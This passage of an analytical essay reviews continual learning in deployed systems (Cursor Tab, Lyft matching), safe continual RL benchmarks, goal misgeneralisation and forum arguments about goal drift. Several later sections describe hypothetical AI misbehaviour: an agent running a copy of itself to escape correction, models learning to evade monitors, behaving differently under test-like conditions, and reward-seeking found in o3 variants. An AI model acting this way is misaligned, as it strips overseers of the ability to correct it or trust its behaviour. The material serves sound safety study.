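Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to the company's 2025 account, which Behdin and colleagues summarise, its developers treat each request as a one-step episode and train the model on how users respond. Their method is on-policy, so each update makes the earlier responses out of date. They therefore release a new version, collect responses and train again every 1.5 to 2 hours. A two-hour cycle covers about 33 million requests.

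A simple invented reward shows how such training can reduce the number of suggestions. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.7, a rejected one −0.3, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3.

The model should then show a suggestion only if p is above 30%.

The company reported that Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions and that the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more accepted code. For example, with an initial acceptance rate of 25%, 1,000 suggestions with 250 acceptances would become 790 suggestions with 253 acceptances, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 750 to 537.

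Behdin and colleagues present these figures as evidence for agents that never stop learning, but they do not say what the baseline was. A model trained once on real users' responses and then frozen might have achieved much of the same gain. To measure how much continual updating adds, the company would have to compare the constantly updated model with copies frozen after the first round or retrained weekly.

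They also report no test of forgetting. The mix of users probably changes over the day as different parts of the world start work, so a two-hour cycle could favour the programming languages and habits of the users active at the time. Training on the model's own suggestions may limit forgetting, as it often does for language models, but only a test on users from an earlier cycle would show whether it does so here.

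### Lyft

Lyft's matching system decides which driver to send to each rider. Behdin and colleagues describe the 2021 version as the first documented ride-hailing system that kept learning from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the supply available for later requests. Demand also varies with the hour, the season and one-off events.

The system keeps updating its estimates of value from the results of its matches. Suppose a driver could take either of two riders. One would pay 10 to go to a quiet suburb, where the driver can then expect to earn another 3. The other would pay 8 to go downtown, where the driver can then expect to earn another 7. The downtown trip is better, at 15 against 13. If a concert in the suburb is about to end and expected earnings there rise to 9, the suburban trip becomes the better one, at 19, but a system with frozen estimates would still send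 the driver downtown.

Lyft reported that the new system brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year, shortened waits and added millions of rides. Spread over the hundreds of millions of matches the platform makes each year, $30 million is at most about 15 cents per match. Lyft tested the system with switchback experiments, in which the whole market alternates between two policies. Riders share drivers, so if the company had instead assigned individual riders to different policies, one policy could have taken drivers away from the other and distorted the comparison.

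A switchback experiment can give good evidence that one complete system earns more than another. Lyft's team attributes the gain to online adaptation, but Behdin and colleagues do not describe the earlier system in enough detail to rule out other causes. If the earlier system ignored where a trip would leave the driver, for instance, estimates of future earnings would have improved it even without being updated. A switchback comparing the learning system with a copy that uses last week's estimates would isolate the effect of continued learning. As with Cursor Tab, Behdin and colleagues report no measure of forgetting, such as how the system performs when a rare event recurs.

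### The case for frozen policies and scheduled retraining

A company can test a frozen policy thoroughly, list its known failures and go back to it if a later version goes wrong. Lyft's team itself wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Many companies also retrain their models regularly. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining counts as continual learning if the agent decides when to do it. They object that people usually make this decision and may not notice when or how the policy should change.

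By that standard, their own commercial examples are less clear-cut. A team that releases a new model every two hours may still be following a schedule that engineers set. So Cursor Tab is good evidence for frequent retraining, but weaker evidence that an agent should control its own updates.

How often to retrain depends on the cost of each round and the speed of change. Suppose a frozen policy's daily losses grow by d dollars each day after training, and each retraining, including the tests, costs c dollars. If the company retrains every K days, its average daily cost is

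dK/2 + c/K,

which is lowest when K = √(2c/d). With d = 10 and c = 500, the company should retrain every 10 days, at a cost of $100 a day. If losses grow ten times as fast, it should retrain about every three days, at a cost of about $316 a day. In this simple model, that is the most continual learning could save, and its own monitoring costs and mistakes would reduce the saving.

Continued learning also depends on a reliable reward signal. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which may have many instruments measuring its work in a factory but gets only occasional feedback in a home. A failing sensor can also corrupt the signal. A frozen policy may act badly while the sensor is faulty, but a learning policy may also retain what it learned from the faulty data after the sensor is repaired. Behdin and colleagues therefore limit their argument to cases where the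 signal is reliable.

On safety, Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't necessarily safe, because it becomes less suitable as the world changes. This is true of the rusting pendulum. Their other argument, that frozen policies are risky because they need human intervention, is weaker. Intervention takes time, but it also lets people test the new version before anyone depends on it. They themselves advise companies to monitor the learner constantly and to have a fallback policy in case it behaves unexpectedly.

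### When the tested policy has changed

A forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes the safety problem as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Developers can currently make safety training and testing the last steps before release. If the model keeps learning from its work after release, people are no longer using the version that passed the tests.

Even a small change in the policy weakens the guarantee that tests provide. Suppose a policy failed in 0.1% of test episodes, each 200 steps long, and has since moved by a KL divergence of 0.0001 per step. The inequality that Luo and colleagues used to limit losses on old tasks also applies to failure rates. It allows an increase of up to

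√(200 × 0.0001 / 2) = 0.1,

so the new policy could fail in as many as 10.1% of episodes. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.2%, the divergence would have to stay within 0.00000001 per step. This is a worst case, and most small updates would do much less harm. It also assumes that the environment is the same as in the tests, which is often untrue of a system that needs to keep learning.

Developers could test copies of the model at regular intervals, but this is expensive, and a copy without the model's accumulated memories may behave differently. According to the post, months of experience form chains of cause and effect that are hard to imitate in a test. The post rates the risk as much lower if updates are bounded, so that the model cannot move arbitrarily far from the tested version, and if people can read what it has learned. People may be able to read notes in a text file, but they generally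 cannot read changes to billions of weights.

### Safety limits in three simulated environments

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured whether agents keep to a safety limit while they adapt. They use a constrained MDP, which adds a cost for unsafe behaviour and a limit on the expected total cost. For the current task τ, the agent should maximise its expected return subject to two conditions:

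V^(κ)(π) ≥ V^(κ)(π*_κ) − ε for every earlier task κ,

C^(κ)(π) ≤ d^(κ) for every earlier task and the current one.

V is the expected return, π*_κ is the best policy the agent found for task κ, and ε is how much forgetting the designer will tolerate. C is the expected cost and d is its limit. The agent therefore has to remember how to do old tasks both well and safely.

They built three simulated environments:

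- A two-legged running robot loses its back or front leg and later gets it back, with a change every million steps. It should not exceed 3.21 metres per second.
- A four-legged robot loses its two front or two back legs in the same way, with a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second.
- A robot arm closes a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is its tilt in degrees.

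Coursey and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with three algorithms for safe learning, two for reducing forgetting and two of their own. The agents had information about when the task changed. The limits were soft, so an agent could continue after exceeding them. Among the safe algorithms, CPO restricts each update to keep the expected cost under the limit, and CPPO-PID automatically adjusts the weight of a cost penalty.

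The paper's own methods, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, both add EWC, the penalty on changes to important weights, to PPO. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. On the two-legged robot, speeding has a cost of 1 per step, so the penalty is 5. The robot's reward is roughly its speed, so exceeding the limit would give a higher net reward than obeying it only above about 8.2 metres per second. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but counts unsafe steps less when it calculates which weights were important, so that the agent is freer to forget what it did in them.

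The table gives averages over five runs and all tasks. Forgetting is the drop in performance between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, relative to how much the agent had learned.

| Method | Two-legged robot: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
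| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

On the two-legged robot, Safe EWC had 95% lower cost than PPO and 22% lower reward. It also had the lowest cost on the four-legged robot. With the arm, it rarely completed a task. The agent loses 450 reward at every step while the mug is on its side, so it may have learned to avoid the mug rather than reach past it. Low cost can also be a sign of failure on the running robots, because a robot that cannot run stays under the speed limit.

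Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe algorithms tend to forget more, but their results clearly support this only for CPO. CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO on the two-legged robot, and PPO-Lag, another safe method, forgot the least of all on the four-legged one. CPO also builds on a different learning algorithm from the rest, so its safety mechanism may not be the cause of its greater forgetting.

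The most direct evidence about whether the agents remembered safe behaviour comes from the moments when the arm's task changed. CPO's cost rose sharply when the agent first moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. It rose again when the button task returned, so the agent had lost some of the safe behaviour it had previously learned on that task. Safe EWC avoided these peaks, but it rarely succeeded at the tasks and performed worse on them than CPO. It may have avoided the peaks partly by moving the arm less, which would have given it fewer chances to knock over the mug.

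Coursey and colleagues also tested moving the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss. The results for the two-legged robot matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. A recorded cost is a fixed number that does not depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss would leave the gradient unchanged, and the penalty would have no effect at any strength. This is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that the penalty was too weak.

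### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also become unsafe without losing any skill. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training, then competently pursues that goal after a shift makes the two differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but pursuing either goal earned it in the training levels.

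Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured a similar shortcut in a small language model. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned reward. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing among four options, but less accurate than calculating the answer correctly.

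If the agent keeps learning, a shift that exposes the wrong goal can also correct it. When the coin is moved, running right no longer earns the reward. The correction may be slow if levels like this are rare. If the coin is on the right in 99% of levels, an agent that always runs right misses only 1% of the rewards. The correction may also fade if the coin then stays on the right for a long time, because running right and going to the coin earn the same reward in those levels.

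An agent that keeps learning can still cause harm before it corrects an outdated estimate. Suppose the taxi agent values an action at 1 because the action used to earn that much, but the action now earns −1. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate after n tries is −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below zero after seven tries. If the alternative is worth 0, the agent takes the harmful action seven times before it stops. If each try also carries a 5% risk of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 30%.

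A simulated woodcutting agent that never stopped learning shows what happens when an agent's mistakes change its environment. Its best policy was to chop trees slowly enough for the forest to regrow, but it first learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped out the trees. They eventually grew back, and the agent learned to cut sustainably. Continued learning could correct the mistake only because the designers had allowed the trees to return after being wiped out. Some AI safety researchers add that a sufficiently capable agent might act to prevent such a correction, for example by running a copy of itself where further training could not reach it. The woodcutting experiment provides no evidence about that possibility.

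### Arguments that learning may change a model's goals

A shift can expose a wrong goal that an agent already has. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests three ways that learning after deployment could also give a language model new goals. The post offers arguments for these but no measurements.

The most straightforward problem is that developers lose control over the training data. Before release, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour, but afterwards the model learns from whatever helps it succeed at its job. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The experiment shows that a learning agent can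 receive a questionable objective, but not that the agent's broader goals changed.

A model might also revise its goals by thinking about them. For example, a model that has to be both helpful and honest may notice conflicts between the two and settle them by ranking one above the other. The post uses the term "value systematization" for replacing many separate values with a few simpler ones. A model with lasting memory could keep its conclusions from one conversation to the next, which was not previously possible. How far this would go is uncertain, because a model can think about how to carry out a task without questioning whether the task is worth doing. The post also acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its expectations.

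Goals could spread between copies of a model that share memories or weight updates. A goal that includes influencing future copies would spread more easily, because the model would have a reason to pass it on. Text memories are easier for people to inspect than weights, but easier for an agent to copy.

The post also lists some benefits. Developers could correct a problem soon after it appeared instead of waiting for the next release. A model that remembered its past actions might explain them better, if it was honest. People could also check its written memories for worrying changes. One practical safeguard would be to delay each update until a monitor has approved the behaviour it came from. The post warns against letting the model see the monitor's scores, since the model could then learn to evade the monitor.

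### Traits that help in every context

Another forum post, *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, considers which traits survive when developers keep switching between training objectives. It predicts three patterns:

- If the same mechanism is useful under every objective, each stage of training strengthens it. The post calls the result an ecological generalist.
- If the objectives conflict but the model can tell them apart, it learns a separate behaviour for each and a way of choosing between them.
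- If they conflict and the model cannot tell them apart, each stage partly overwrites the one before, like the taxi's single estimate for the station.

Separate behaviours would make safety tests less reliable, because a model could behave well in conditions that resemble a test and differently elsewhere. A commenter objects that a single abrupt switch between objectives gives a model no reason to learn to choose between behaviours, since the newest one is always right. The model would have such a reason only if the objectives overlapped or kept returning, so the prediction depends on repeated shift.

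Soubki and colleagues provide an equation that makes the argument about shared traits more precise. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let T be its average over the model's answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in T is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. The last term is zero if the trait is a property of the answer itself. Suppose half of the answers follow a hint. An update multiplies the probability of these answers by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%.

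The covariance can change sign under repeated shift. If a trait gains 0.02 per update in one context and loses 0.02 in the next, ten updates in each leave it where it started. A trait that gains 0.01 per update in both contexts rises by 0.2 over the same twenty updates. This supports the post's claim about shared traits, but the equation alone cannot identify which traits those will be. The equation also holds for any update, so its close fit to the measured changes in Soubki and colleagues' runs mainly confirms that their estimates were accurate. Each run used a fixed training distribution.

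Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related mathematical framework for why some traits become more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, proposes a similar hypothesis. In that model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to dominate.

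A simplified calculation, separate from either model, shows why variety could matter. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which is initially 1,000 times as likely as a general strategy that works everywhere. Each successful update multiplies a strategy's weight by the same factor, and all the updates in training would together multiply it by e¹⁰. With one environment, both strategies gain equally, so the trick stays 1,000 times as likely. With ten environments, each trick gains from only a tenth of the updates and grows by a factor of e, while the general strategy gains from all of them and grows by e¹⁰. The general strategy's relative gain is e⁹, or about 8,100, which makes it about eight times as likely as each trick.

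In this calculation, the order of the updates makes no difference. The forum post adds the claim that training in alternating stages has different effects from training on a mixture. Forgetting could produce such a difference, because a trick that works in one environment may fade while the model trains in others, whereas a general strategy gets constant practice. Slow alternation could have the opposite effect by giving the model time to specialise again at each stage. A commenter on the post describes a small experiment that fits this second possibility, in which researchers trained transformers on regression problems while changing the set of problems. Some networks learned a general method, while others kept replacing memorised solutions with new ones. Memorisation was more common when the problems changed more slowly.

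Evidence from a large model is less direct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Four of the versions came from successive stages of one training run without safety training, and the later ones acted more in line with what the grader rewarded. The run did not vary the diversity or order of the tasks separately, so it cannot show that either caused this change. To test the claim about timing, researchers could give two copies of a model the same tasks and the same number of updates, mixing the tasks for one copy and alternating them in long stages for the other.
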